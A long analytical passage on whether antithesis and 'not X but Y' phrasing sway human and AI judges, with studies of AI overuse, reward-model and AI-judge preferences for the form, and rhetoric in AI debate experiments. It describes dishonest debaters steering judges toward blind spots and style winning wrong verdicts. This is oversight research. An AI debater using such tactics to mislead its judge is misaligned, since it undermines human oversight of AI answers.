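### Telling readers to ignore the style

Schwarz's account implies that ease of processing should stop influencing people once they attribute it to something irrelevant. It should also influence them less when they have better information and are willing and able to use it.

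McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested a warning of this kind in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). Readers again rated rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", as more accurate than versions without the rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". This advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned readers to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

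In the earlier experiment, everyone denied that rhyme makes a saying more accurate, but the rhyming versions still scored higher. The warning may have worked because it made people apply their belief that style is irrelevant while they were rating. Or they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for and marked the rhymes down.

The instruction would be harder to follow with antithesis. Changing "reveals" to "unmasks" in "alcohol reveals" removes the rhyme and keeps the claim, but the opposed words in an antithesis are usually part of the claim. A judge who tries to ignore the style of "A pen can slip; a stone will stay" has to decide whether the contrast between pen and stone is decoration or argument. For the library debater, it is nearly the whole argument. A judge who ignored it as style would reach the right verdict, but might also ignore "The stone dates the walls; the minutes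 date the readers", where the contrast is what matters.

### Liked, remembered and applauded

Readers of the German proverbs preferred the rhetorical versions on aesthetic grounds, but did not always expect them to be more persuasive. Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues showed 20 people four versions of each proverb and asked which they would choose to get someone to follow its advice. The odds of choosing the version with rhyme, metre and brevity were 1.9 times the odds of choosing the plain one. The odds were only 0.63 times those of the plain one for the version with rhyme alone, and 0.28 times for the version with metre and brevity but no rhyme. These participants were predicting what would persuade someone else. When the researchers asked people in a pilot study how persuasive they themselves found the proverbs, the answers were inconclusive.

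Evidence about memory is more limited. In experiments described in the Psychonomic Society's *Roses are red, violets are blue*, undergraduates read rhyming poems and had to recognise a word from an earlier line. They were faster when the current line rhymed with the earlier one, but only once they had reached the rhyming word. The rhyme seems to have reminded them of the earlier line. An antithesis without rhyme lacks this cue, although one half of a familiar pair of opposites might remind readers of the other.

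Kara-Yakoubian gives John F. Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you" as an example of a memorable antimetabole, and notes that few people remember the many other ways Kennedy expressed the same thought. But the line is also an antithesis and a corrective negation, and it comes from a famous president's inaugural address, so we can't tell which of these made it memorable. Even if balanced phrasing reliably improved memory, it's unclear how much that would matter in debate. A judge with a transcript can reread the evidence, but one who relies on memory at the end of a long exchange might remember the phrase about ink and stone and forget what the minutes recorded.

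Applause at political speeches is the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory. Heritage and Greatbatch (1986), in *Generating applause*, studied 476 speeches at British party conferences in 1981. They found that seven rhetorical formats, including contrast, accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the applause. The pattern was similar across parties, senior and junior speakers, and popular and unpopular messages. Delivery also strongly affected whether audiences responded.

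Contrast helps an audience clap together because people can predict when the sentence will end. For example, once a speaker has said what the other party does and begins to say what their own party does, listeners know roughly when the speaker will finish. Demetrius's bored listeners used the same predictability to call out the endings. Applause can therefore reflect good timing as well as agreement. The 70 per cent figure also doesn't show how often a contrast failed to get applause, and speakers may save their contrasts for attacks on opponents, which a party conference would probably cheer in any wording. *Claps and Claptrap*, a later review of this research, also considers the content of speeches, their delivery and uninvited applause.

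None of these studies tracked whether people acted on a well-phrased claim. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh mention a high-stakes case, the trial of O. J. Simpson, in which defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran told the jury, "If the gloves don't fit, you must acquit". They observe that the rhyme distracts from a doubtful proposition, since the jury had to consider all the evidence and not just the gloves. The jury acquitted Simpson, but it had heard a great deal of other evidence over a long trial, and nobody can say whether the rhyme changed any votes.

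### From a saying to a debate

Style may influence judgments of sayings unusually easily because it is hard to say what would make a saying false. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask whether "Woes unite foes" requires real comradeship or only a pause in hostilities. Someone who rates its accuracy as seven instead of five has made no identifiable mistake. By contrast, a judge who decides that the Aldmere library opened before the railway arrived is wrong. Experiments on repetition suggest that ease of reading can also affect belief in factual statements, so style may matter even when there is a correct answer. But repetition makes a sentence easy to read in a different way, and its effect on belief in trivia doesn't show that antithesis would have the same effect.

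The people rating sayings also had no evidence beyond their own experience, and nobody argued with the sayings. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people judge a message by its beauty when they lack the evidence or motivation to examine it. A debate should weaken that tendency, because it supplies evidence and gives an opponent a reason to attack the bad inference. It should help most when the judge can check the minutes of June 1903 and so has little need to go by how an argument sounds. A judge who knows the records only from the debaters' descriptions is closer to the position of the undergraduates who rated the sayings.

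Debate could increase the effect because a human judge reads two debaters one after the other. Schwarz notes that people react more to changes in fluency than to a constant level of it, so experiments tend to find stronger effects when the same person sees both easy and difficult material. If one debater writes balanced sentences and the other writes clumsy ones, the judge will notice how easy or hard each is to read more than someone who read only one of them. The contrast is much smaller if both write equally well.

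## Do AI systems overuse the figure, and do AI evaluators reward it?

The experiments on sayings tested human readers, but in many AI debates the judge and both speakers are language models. Two studies from October 2026 counted how often such models use phrases related to antithesis and tested whether AI evaluators prefer text that contains them. One study counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y", and the other counted "rather than" in English research papers. Neither count would include "The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone", which is an antithesis without either phrase. The findings therefore concern corrective negation and similar constructions, and apply to antithesis only where a correction is also an antithesis.

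### How often AI systems write it

By 2026, many readers took "it's not X, it's Y" as a sign of AI writing. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that Barron's found the phrasing in 208 corporate documents in a single year. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) cites an estimate from Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. An OpenAI product manager acknowledged to Oremus that ChatGPT uses the construction too often.

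Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and searched the 5,285 usable answers for *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin "not X, but Y". They also searched human writing, including answers on community websites, exam solutions and student essays, and found 0.94 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters. The models' rates ranged from 2.38 for GLM to 8.68 for DeepSeek, or 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. These multiples are rough because the human rate is based on only 38 occurrences and the people were answering different prompts.

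In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019, before AI-assisted writing was common, with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, about a sevenfold increase. "X, not Y" rose about fourfold, but "instead of" fell by roughly a third, so not every form of contrast became more common.

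Nobody knows how much of each 2026 paper an AI system wrote. To get text of known origin, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words, even when the title and abstract came from 2019. Three Claude models used it less, but still around ten times as often as the people who wrote the 2019 originals. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used it no more than those people did.

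The excess also depends on the kind of writing. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted "not X but Y" and its variants in English texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2. In argumentative essays, the closest of these genres to debate, the rates were 22.0 for the models and 17.2 for people, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Boggia's samples were small, and the human essays and speeches were mostly from the nineteenth century. Even so, the essay result is a reason not to assume that AI debaters use the figure more than human debaters would.

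### When a correction is called for

A debater who writes "The library opened not in 1898 but in 1903" may be doing what the debate requires, but a raw count doesn't distinguish this sentence from antitheses used only for effect. Peng and colleagues therefore designed a test to separate the two, using four questions answered in order.

1. Does the sentence deny something true, or credit someone with a view they don't hold? If so, the use is defective.
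2. Does it really reject X and put Y in its place?
3. Does anything in the context give a reason to consider X?
4. Does rejecting X add something that the reader doesn't already have?

A use that passes all four is substantive. One that isn't defective but fails a later question is optional, meaning correct but unneeded.

Their example is an answer telling someone with a slow computer that "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", meaning that the computer is slowed by how fast the disk reads and writes, not by the processor. The correction is useful if the person has said that a new processor didn't help. The sentence fails the third question if nobody has mentioned the processor, and the fourth if the answer has already ruled the processor out.

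Of 307 uses by the five models, 162 (52.8%) were optional, 141 were substantive and four were defective. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were optional. The models' optional uses tended to come late in an answer. Those that only repeated an earlier point appeared a median of 86% of the way through, often after a phrase that introduced a summary.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' answers, and people then reviewed the labels. The categories are not clear-cut. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled the same 100 cases and agreed on the main category in 77.

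In a debate, an antithesis would easily pass the third question, because the opponent's answer always gives the debater a reason to write "not X". The first question would be the hard one. In the library dispute, the debater defending the wrong date could write, "The library opened not in 1903 but in 1898." This sentence rejects the opponent's answer and adds information. Its only defect is that it is false, and a judge who already knew that wouldn't need the debate.

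The test would help more when the opponent never held the rejected position. Suppose the debater for 1898 writes, "History is not what a clerk remembers, but what a town builds." The debater for 1903 cited minutes from the month in question and said nothing about memory. A judge who asks where the rejected claim came from can see that nobody made it.

### What reward models prefer

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. To find out whether reward models like corrective negation, Peng and colleagues edited each answer and compared the scores. In terms of the library, the versions they compared were like these:

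- **Original:** "The library opened not in 1898 but in 1903."
- **Reordered:** "The library opened in 1903, not in 1898."
- **Y alone:** "The library opened in 1903."

Reordering the sentence is a better test of style than cutting it down to Y, because reordering changes only the order of the content. Cutting also removes information that an evaluator might reasonably want.

Three reward models, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias, scored the original order higher in 68 to 77% of untied comparisons where the correction was optional. ArmoRM showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, while InternLM2 scored the reordered version higher more often than not. To rule out accidental differences in quality, the researchers then kept only pairs that another model had rated equal on every general measure of quality. These pairs include both needed and optional corrections, and the percentages again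 exclude ties.

| Reward model | Original preferred to reordered | Original preferred to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 of 46 (78%) | 39 of 57 (68%) |
| Skywork | 30 of 41 (73%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| OffsetBias | 38 of 52 (73%) | 29 of 55 (53%) |
| ArmoRM | 24 of 44 (55%) | 38 of 55 (69%) |
| InternLM2 | 16 of 44 (36%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |

The samples are small, and ties were common. Skywork gave the same score to both orders in another 26 pairs. InternLM2's opposite preference suggests that not every reward model learns to favor the form.

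Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a similar experiment in English, using 424 sentences from research papers. They used four reward models to score each sentence with and without its "rather than" clause. All four scored the full sentence higher in 76 to 89% of cases. Because reward models tend to favor longer text, the researchers also tested a third version, which replaced the clause with one of the same length that contained no contrast. This version recovered more than half of the lost score. The original still scored higher in 67 to 71% of cases, and differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain why.

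Something other than contrast may explain the remaining preference. Each sentence had only one replacement clause, and the original may have scored higher because it was more informative or fit better. With sentences from 2019 papers, the original's advantage over the replacement was clear for only two of the four models. All four are from the Skywork family, and one is the model that Peng and colleagues used, so the English result partly retests an evaluator already known to prefer the Mandarin form.

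### What AI judges prefer

Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol to compare pairs of answers, which is closer to what a debate judge does. Each model saw the pairs in both orders and chose the better answer, considering correctness, relevance, concision and other qualities. A strong preference for the original counted as 1, a slight one as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, a slight preference for the other answer as 0.25 and a strong one as 0.

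Where the context gave no reason for the correction, Claude's average was 0.630 for the original against Y alone and 0.563 against the reordered version. A judge would average 0.630 if it slightly preferred the original about half the time and called the rest ties. GPT-6.1-sol's averages were 0.519 and 0.517, which correspond to a slight preference in about one comparison in 14.

Neither judge favored the construction more when the context called for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's averages for needed corrections were 0.632 and 0.567, almost identical to its averages for corrections that nothing in the context had prompted. For GPT-6.1-sol the differences were 0.002 or less. This is surprising for the comparison with Y alone, because deleting a needed correction removes something useful, while deleting an unneeded one makes the answer more concise. Mistakes in the labels might hide some real sensitivity.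 But Claude had produced the first version of those labels, so it could apply the distinction at least roughly when asked, though it did not seem to use it when choosing the better answer.

Two answers about sport show how this happens. In one, a swimmer with a long history of injury says in a victory speech that they thought of every morning of the past few years, not of touching the wall. The correction works because a new champion would naturally think of the finish. The other answer says that Lionel Messi's World Cup title came not because he finally won, but because he had given more than twenty years for this redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning, and a team does get the title by winning the final. An AI judge called this sentence "slightly odd logically", but preferred it anyway because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

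That explanation is more worrying for debate than the averages, because the judge identified the weak reasoning and still gave the style more weight. But it is only one comment on a piece of sports writing, where passion is a legitimate virtue.

AI judges have a far stronger preference for some other features of style than for corrective negation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges for what it calls style bias, using pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

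No evaluator in these experiments chose between opposed factual claims. The original and reordered versions have the same meaning, so a judge who prefers either has made no factual mistake. In a debate about the library, one side would argue "not in 1898 but in 1903" and the other "not in 1903 but in 1898", each with evidence. A preference between versions with the same content may have little effect when one side has stronger evidence.

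### Where the habit comes from

If evaluators reward the construction, training on their choices could make it more common. Developers often train models on preference data, in which a person or an AI model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four English datasets of this kind, controlling for answer length. In the two rated by people, an answer with "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being preferred. In the two rated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09.

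"Not only X but Y" did well in all four datasets. The AI raters tended to choose against plain "not X but Y", with odds of 0.94 and 0.81, although one group of human raters favoured it. So the judges' mild preference in the Mandarin experiment does not hold for every AI evaluator, language or variant of the phrase. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons of edited sentences, because the answers in a preference dataset differ in many ways besides one phrase.

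Peng and colleagues also found the Mandarin form more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, by 14.7% in the data for a model called Tülu 3 and 26.5% in the data for OLMo 2. But the phrase was very rare in both datasets, and in the Tülu data it appeared in only 86 of about 272,000 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones. After the researchers adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds were close to even in both datasets.

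The two studies differ on which stages of training make the construction more frequent. Peng and colleagues found that it became more frequent in all five open model families they studied after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the two families where they could check, it rose again after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs. Zamaraeva and colleagues saw no such rise in Tülu 3, one of those two families. In papers that Tülu 3 wrote from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 0.44 uses per 1,000 words after fine-tuning to 0.22 after preference optimization.

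Both results could be right, since they concern different phrases in different languages and kinds of text. Both are also fragile. Tülu 3's rise in Mandarin amounted to one extra use in about 65,000 characters, and its fall in English depended on about a dozen papers at each stage. In another family, OLMo 2, the rise after fine-tuning became a fall when Peng and colleagues left out answers that had been cut short. Both studies found that these open models use the construction much less than the commercial ones do. Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so neither study could examine the models that use it most.

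Other explanations are harder to test. Oremus describes a theory that the construction makes text easier to predict, because a model can start with the obvious description, reject it, and then more easily reach a more striking one. Zamaraeva and colleagues summarise Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y* as blaming reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software checks whether an answer is right. Boggia suspects the cause is human raters who like confident prose, but infers this partly from research on single words such as "delve".

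An instruction can also change how often models use the figure. The UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from models that were told to follow a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that, compared with the helpfulness principle, the honesty principle multiplied the odds of "not X but Y" by 1.34 and of "rather than" by 1.15, but multiplied the odds of "not only X but Y" by 0.68. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instruction must have caused these differences. The models date from 2023, but if newer ones respond in the same way, telling both debaters to be honest could make both of them write more corrections.

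### Whether readers tire of it

Zamaraeva and colleagues began studying "rather than" after it annoyed them in papers they were reviewing. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. One found 11.5% of the randomly chosen 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, compared with 1.6% and none of the 2019 uses. A 2026 paper contained eight uses on average, so each annotator could expect to find at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one annotator, only 13 annoyed both.

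The annoying uses tended to praise the preferred option and criticize the rejected one, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". People who had not seen the annoyance labels were also more likely to call the rejected option a straw man in these uses, though they often disagreed about which options were straw men. Scientists may dislike this because they expect a paper to be neutral, but a debate judge might not mind, since a judge expects each side to attack the other.

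AI evaluators do not seem to penalize the writing that irritates human readers. Three of the four reward models gave more credit to clauses that annoyed the first annotator than to those that did not, even after adjusting for length. The second annotator's labels showed no such pattern. A model would therefore have earned extra reward for at least some of the sentences that put off a human reader.

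The annotators didn't address whether irritation makes a claim less believable. It could do so by leading readers to suspect that an AI wrote the passage. Two other readers in the study rated how likely it was that an AI had written each passage. They gave higher ratings to passages with "rather than", though neither could reliably distinguish GPT's papers from those of 2019. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" simply as a complaint about generic or shallow writing. A judge who makes the same association might take a neat correction as a sign that the argument lacks substance.

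Studies of AI labels give mixed evidence on whether such suspicion weakens an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support for the policies by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was.

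Other readers have reacted badly to AI authorship. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers complained that authors relied too much on AI, mostly after learning that AI had written at least half of the text.

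A judge in an AI debate already knows that both debaters are AI systems, so the judge learns nothing new from a phrase that gives away an AI author. Dibia cites earlier research in which readers came to distrust AI writing when they saw a mixture of human and AI texts, and a debate between two AIs has no such mixture. Overuse could still matter, because a judge who reads dozens of debates may stop noticing "not X but Y", as Quintilian would have expected, or come to resent it.

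That resentment could hurt the debater who is right. Someone defending 1903 has to explain that the stone gives the date of the walls, not of the opening, and this correction has the same form as the sentences judges have learned to dislike.

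## When could phrasing make the weaker answer win?

A judge can enjoy a balanced sentence and still vote for the other side. For antithesis to make the weaker answer win, four things have to be true together:

1. The figure makes a judge more likely to choose the side that uses it.
2. The side with the weaker answer gets more from it than the other side does.
3. The opponent's reply doesn't undo the gain.
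4. The evidence is close enough for what remains of the gain to decide the verdict.

No published experiment seems to have tested all four for antithesis, so the case for each one rests on evidence about something nearby.

### Do judges respond to the figure?

People rated antimetaboles as slightly more accurate than paraphrases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mildly preferred answers with "not X but Y" to reordered versions with the same meaning. Effects like these probably don't vanish entirely when the reader has to pick a winner.

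The effects of phrasing might become too small to matter in a debate, though, because the judge has so much else to go on. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes an experiment in which people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, argued about stories that the judge had not read. The judges got 84% of 154 debates right, and the researchers looked for the cause of each of the roughly 24 errors. They attributed 8% of the errors, or about two debates, to rhetoric and style. Far more often, the judge had missed a clear argument (38%) or the honest debater had failed to present important evidence (46%).

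The 8% is probably a low estimate. Someone reading a transcript can spot a judge who fell for a dramatic speech, but a judge who believed a sentence because it was easy to read would say only that the argument was convincing. None of the students who rated rhyming sayings as more accurate thought that rhyme had anything to do with accuracy. The researchers also found that the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge's in 29% of the errors, and good phrasing may have helped with some of those. Antithesis probably has some effect on some judges, but nobody knows how much.

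### Does falsehood gain more than truth?

Antithesis can favour the wrong answer only if it helps the debater defending that answer more than it helps the opponent. This could happen if only that debater uses it, or if it works better for false claims than for true ones.

Phrasing might help the weaker answer more because a debater with the wrong answer can pick whichever contrast sounds best, while an honest opponent has to find one that fits the records. The truth may also take longer to explain. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model in which the world consists of many separate features and each argument reveals one. Suppose a claim is true only if ten features all have the right value. The debater defending it must reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Kovařík and Carey call such questions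 unfair. Having to make ten points also leaves the debater less room for style.

Carro and colleagues did not vary phrasing, but they found a hint that false views can be more persuasive. The persuasion took place among AI judges, who read a debate and then discussed it in groups of three. When all three were copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups that mixed different models. The researchers had also instructed some judges to start from false beliefs, and those judges may have held on to them more firmly.

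Antithesis may help the correct answer more than the wrong one. "The stone dates the walls; the minutes date the readers" draws a distinction that the judge can check against both records, so the neat wording makes a correct point easier to grasp. A false antithesis gives the opponent a short, definite claim to attack. Kovařík and Carey expect debate to work better when debaters make general claims and must stand by them, because the debater who describes the world accurately will find it easier to stay consistent. A debater who says "A pen can slip; a stone will stay" has to defend the idea that a lasting record is an accurate one.

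Human judges, at least, seem to find the correct side's arguments more persuasive. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The same AI model argued both sides, so neither had a general advantage in writing ability.

None of this shows that antithesis suits false claims better than true ones. An imbalance is more likely to arise because only one debater uses it, for instance when an honest debater spends the whole turn explaining the minutes and the opponent spends it on the stone.

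### Can a reply undo the gain?

An honest debater can sometimes answer in few words. The line about walls and readers takes ten, and it exposes the worst flaw in the case for 1898. But a true answer isn't always that short. "A pen can slip; a stone will stay" is eight words long, while a plain reply might take 23: "A stone lasts, but lasting doesn't make it accurate, and even an accurate stone could date the building work instead of the opening."

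Kovařík and Carey's model includes a version of this problem, which they call distracting evidence. A debater makes a plausible but misleading argument, and the opponent must spend one or more rounds rebutting it. If the judge runs out of patience before the rebuttal is complete, the verdict may rest on a superficial impression.

The weaker answer can also win if the judge doesn't use a correct reply. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve concerned logical reasoning, and in 11 of those the judge chose wrongly because of its own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

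Still, many wrong verdicts follow a poor reply or no reply, which suggests that better debaters could prevent them. Khan and colleagues attributed most of the errors in their debates to the correct debater's performance, mainly a poor choice of quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent in 21% of the errors, and that the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%, before either debater could reply.

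These figures concern bad arguments, but a reply may defeat an argument without removing the impression its wording made. A judge might accept that the durability of stone proves nothing and still feel that the debater for 1898 argued better. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about emotionally convincing points.

Timing also matters because, as Kovařík and Carey observe, a debater can make much bolder claims when they know the opponent can't respond. When debaters speak simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds, both final speeches go unanswered, so a debater with one good antithesis would benefit from saving it for the end. Kovařík and Carey suggest a check for debates with alternating turns. If reversing the speaking order changes the result by much, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth.

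### How close does the evidence have to be?

A simple model helps here. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements of antithesis. Let *e* be the strength of the evidence for the right answer, as it appears to the judge. Let *b* be the advantage a debater gets from using the figure. Set *r* to 1 if the right side uses it and *w* to 1 if the wrong side does, and to 0 otherwise. The chance of a correct verdict is then the logistic function of *e* + *b*(*r* − *w*):

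P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*e* + *b*(*r* − *w*)]))

*e* and *b* are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An even chance is 0, a 70% chance is 0.85 and a 95% chance is 2.94. Kovařík and Carey show that arguments add up on this scale when each is an independent piece of evidence. In the model, a well-turned phrase counts as one more small argument.

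I take *b* to be 0.35, a value borrowed from an experiment by Liu and colleagues on other devices, including jargon and extra length.

The estimate in that experiment was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.60. The opposing debater's speeches were the same with or without the device, so the estimate may be too high for a debate in which the opponent can answer.

| Chance of a correct verdict without the figure | Only the wrong side uses it | Only the right side uses it | Both use it |
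|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| 70% | 62% | 77% | 70% |
| 55% | 46% | 63% | 55% |

When the evidence is strong, antithesis hardly matters. It makes the wrong side the favourite only if the judge's chance of being right would otherwise be below about 59%. Across the confidence interval for *b*, that threshold runs from 53% to 65%. Antithesis can still do harm above the threshold. In the 70% row, the judge gets about eight more verdicts wrong in every hundred debates when only one side uses it.

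Phrasing should matter less when debate does what it is meant to do and makes the evidence clear, because few decisions will be close. How often that happens varies a great deal. If only the wrong side used antithesis, judges' accuracy would fall from 84% to 79% in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. For Carro and colleagues' human judges, it would fall from 57.6% to 49%, slightly worse than guessing. Both calculations assume that every debate is as hard as the average one. If most are easy and a few are very hard, the loss is smaller.

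A case can also be close for the judge even when the records show which answer is right, since *e* depends on what the judge notices and understands. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. A debater who managed this would have made the case close before phrasing had any effect.

### What happens when both sides use it?

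In the model, each debater does better by using antithesis, whatever the other does. Two debaters trained on the judge's verdicts should therefore both learn to use it, and their advantages cancel. Even haphazard use lowers accuracy only slightly on average. If the judge would otherwise be right 70% of the time, and only the wrong side uses antithesis in half the debates while only the right side uses it in the other half, overall accuracy is 69.5%, although some individual verdicts change.

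When both debaters use antithesis, its effects cancel exactly only if it helps them equally. If it raised the wrong side's log-odds of winning by 0.35 and the right side's by 0.20, accuracy would fall from 70% to 67%.

Phrasing can also cause wrong verdicts when neither side gains more from it than the other. Debaters have limited space. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words a turn, and the human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotations. If style takes up space that evidence would have filled, or draws the judge's attention away from the evidence, *e* shrinks. Halving *e* lowers a 70% chance of a correct verdict to about 60%. It lowers a 95% chance to 81%, a loss of 14 points, whereas one-sided use of antithesis would lower it by only two points.

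Halving is a severe assumption. An eight-word antithesis takes up only 8% of a 100-word turn. A sensible debater would make room for it by cutting the weakest argument, and a compact contrast may even save words.

Distraction seems the greater danger. Kenton and colleagues also read 12 wrong verdicts on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In two of them, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater got it to focus on only part of the question. The contrast between ink and stone could work the same way, by drawing the judge's attention to which record lasts longer and away from what each one records.

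Displacement can also hurt one side more than the other. When debaters use space for style, a case that depends on several small facts loses the most. Suppose the right answer has three arguments worth 0.6 each, and the wrong answer has one worth 0.95. If there is room for every argument, *e* is 0.85 and the judge has a 70% chance of being right. If each debater has room for only one, *e* drops to −0.35 and the chance falls to 41%.

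### What if neither answer is right?

"Not X but Y" can be useful in a debate because the judge is always considering the opponent's answer too. "The library opened not in 1898 but in 1903" shows the judge which two dates are in dispute and which one the speaker defends, which may help a judge with limited attention.

The usual debate format is itself a contrast, since it asks the judge to choose between two answers. This does no harm if one of them must be right, as is nearly the case when the question is whether the library opened before or after the railway. But suppose the question is what year the library opened, and the debaters defend 1898 and 1901. If both dates are wrong, each debater can truthfully refute the other. A judge who hears "not in 1901 but in 1898" may accept the second half because the first half is correct, although disproving one date supports the other only when there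 is no third possibility.

Even carefully chosen questions can have disputable official answers. After each debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it completely arguable in 10% of their ratings and more wrong than right in another 3%. A bad question or a plainly wrong answer contributed to 13% of the judges' errors.

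In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater arguing for 1901 against an opponent who defends 1898 could switch to 1903. Debaters could also admit that they didn't know, and the judge would reward them if they could justify the admission. Experiments that assign both answers in advance remove these options. Kovařík and Carey mention another option, letting the judge disregard a suspicious or uninformative debate. Without some such option, a judge who must choose between 1898 and 1901 will be wrong however carefully they read.

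## Have rhetorical devices changed verdicts in AI debates?

Human judges in AI debates sometimes change their verdicts when one side uses rhetorical devices. In an October 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues found that four devices, none of them antithesis, together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The worked model takes its value of *b* from this experiment.

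### Debates about a missing necklace

The debates were about four short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party, and it disappears. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with big pockets. Liu and colleagues picked the colonel because readers of the original mystery suspected him more than any other innocent guest, so the wrong side had a plausible case.

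Each debate had six speeches, one per side at each of three stages: retelling the facts, accusing a suspect, and rebutting the other side. A language model first wrote a plain version of the debate, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using a rhetorical device. It left the other side's speeches unchanged.

A debater using anchoring kept returning to one early fact and asked whether anything since had outweighed it. A debater using jargon renamed ordinary facts in legal or technical language. In the researchers' example, a delay becomes "a downstream scheduling variance". A debater using verbosity added a second reason with its own supporting facts. The remaining device was one of seven fallacies, including generalising from a single incident and attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument.

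Every story had one plain debate, plus two debates for each combination of device and side, for 68 debates in all. The researchers recruited people online to judge one debate each and paid them a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The judges never saw the original story. After excluding people who read too fast or couldn't recall what the story was about, the researchers had 369 judges.

### How far the verdicts moved

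| Who used a device | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Moving the device from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share by about 17 points. Half of that is the 8.6-point shift (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the device helps both speakers about equally, this shift is the average gain from having it, compared with a debate in which neither side does. The devices probably caused the shift, because the researchers decided which debate each person read.

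The plain debates fit this account badly. First speakers did slightly better when nobody used a device than when they used one themselves. Taken at face value, devices didn't help first speakers and gave second speakers about 21 points. But only 72 people judged plain debates. The statistical model behind the 8.6 points estimates the first speaker's share in those debates at 61.0%, and chance could explain the gap between that estimate and the observed share. So the evidence that devices change verdicts is much stronger than the evidence on how the gain divides between the two speakers.

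Judges named the culprit in about 51% of debates, with or without a device, because the culprit's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser used devices equally often. But the published totals imply that accuracy depended heavily on which side used the device. Judges would have been right roughly 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used it and 43% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did, assuming the two groups of debates were about the same size.

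An accuracy of 51% is also no better than guessing, and in the worked model, a small advantage in phrasing changes the most verdicts at that level of accuracy.

The separate estimates for the four devices are close together:

| Device | Shift towards its user (points) | 95% interval |
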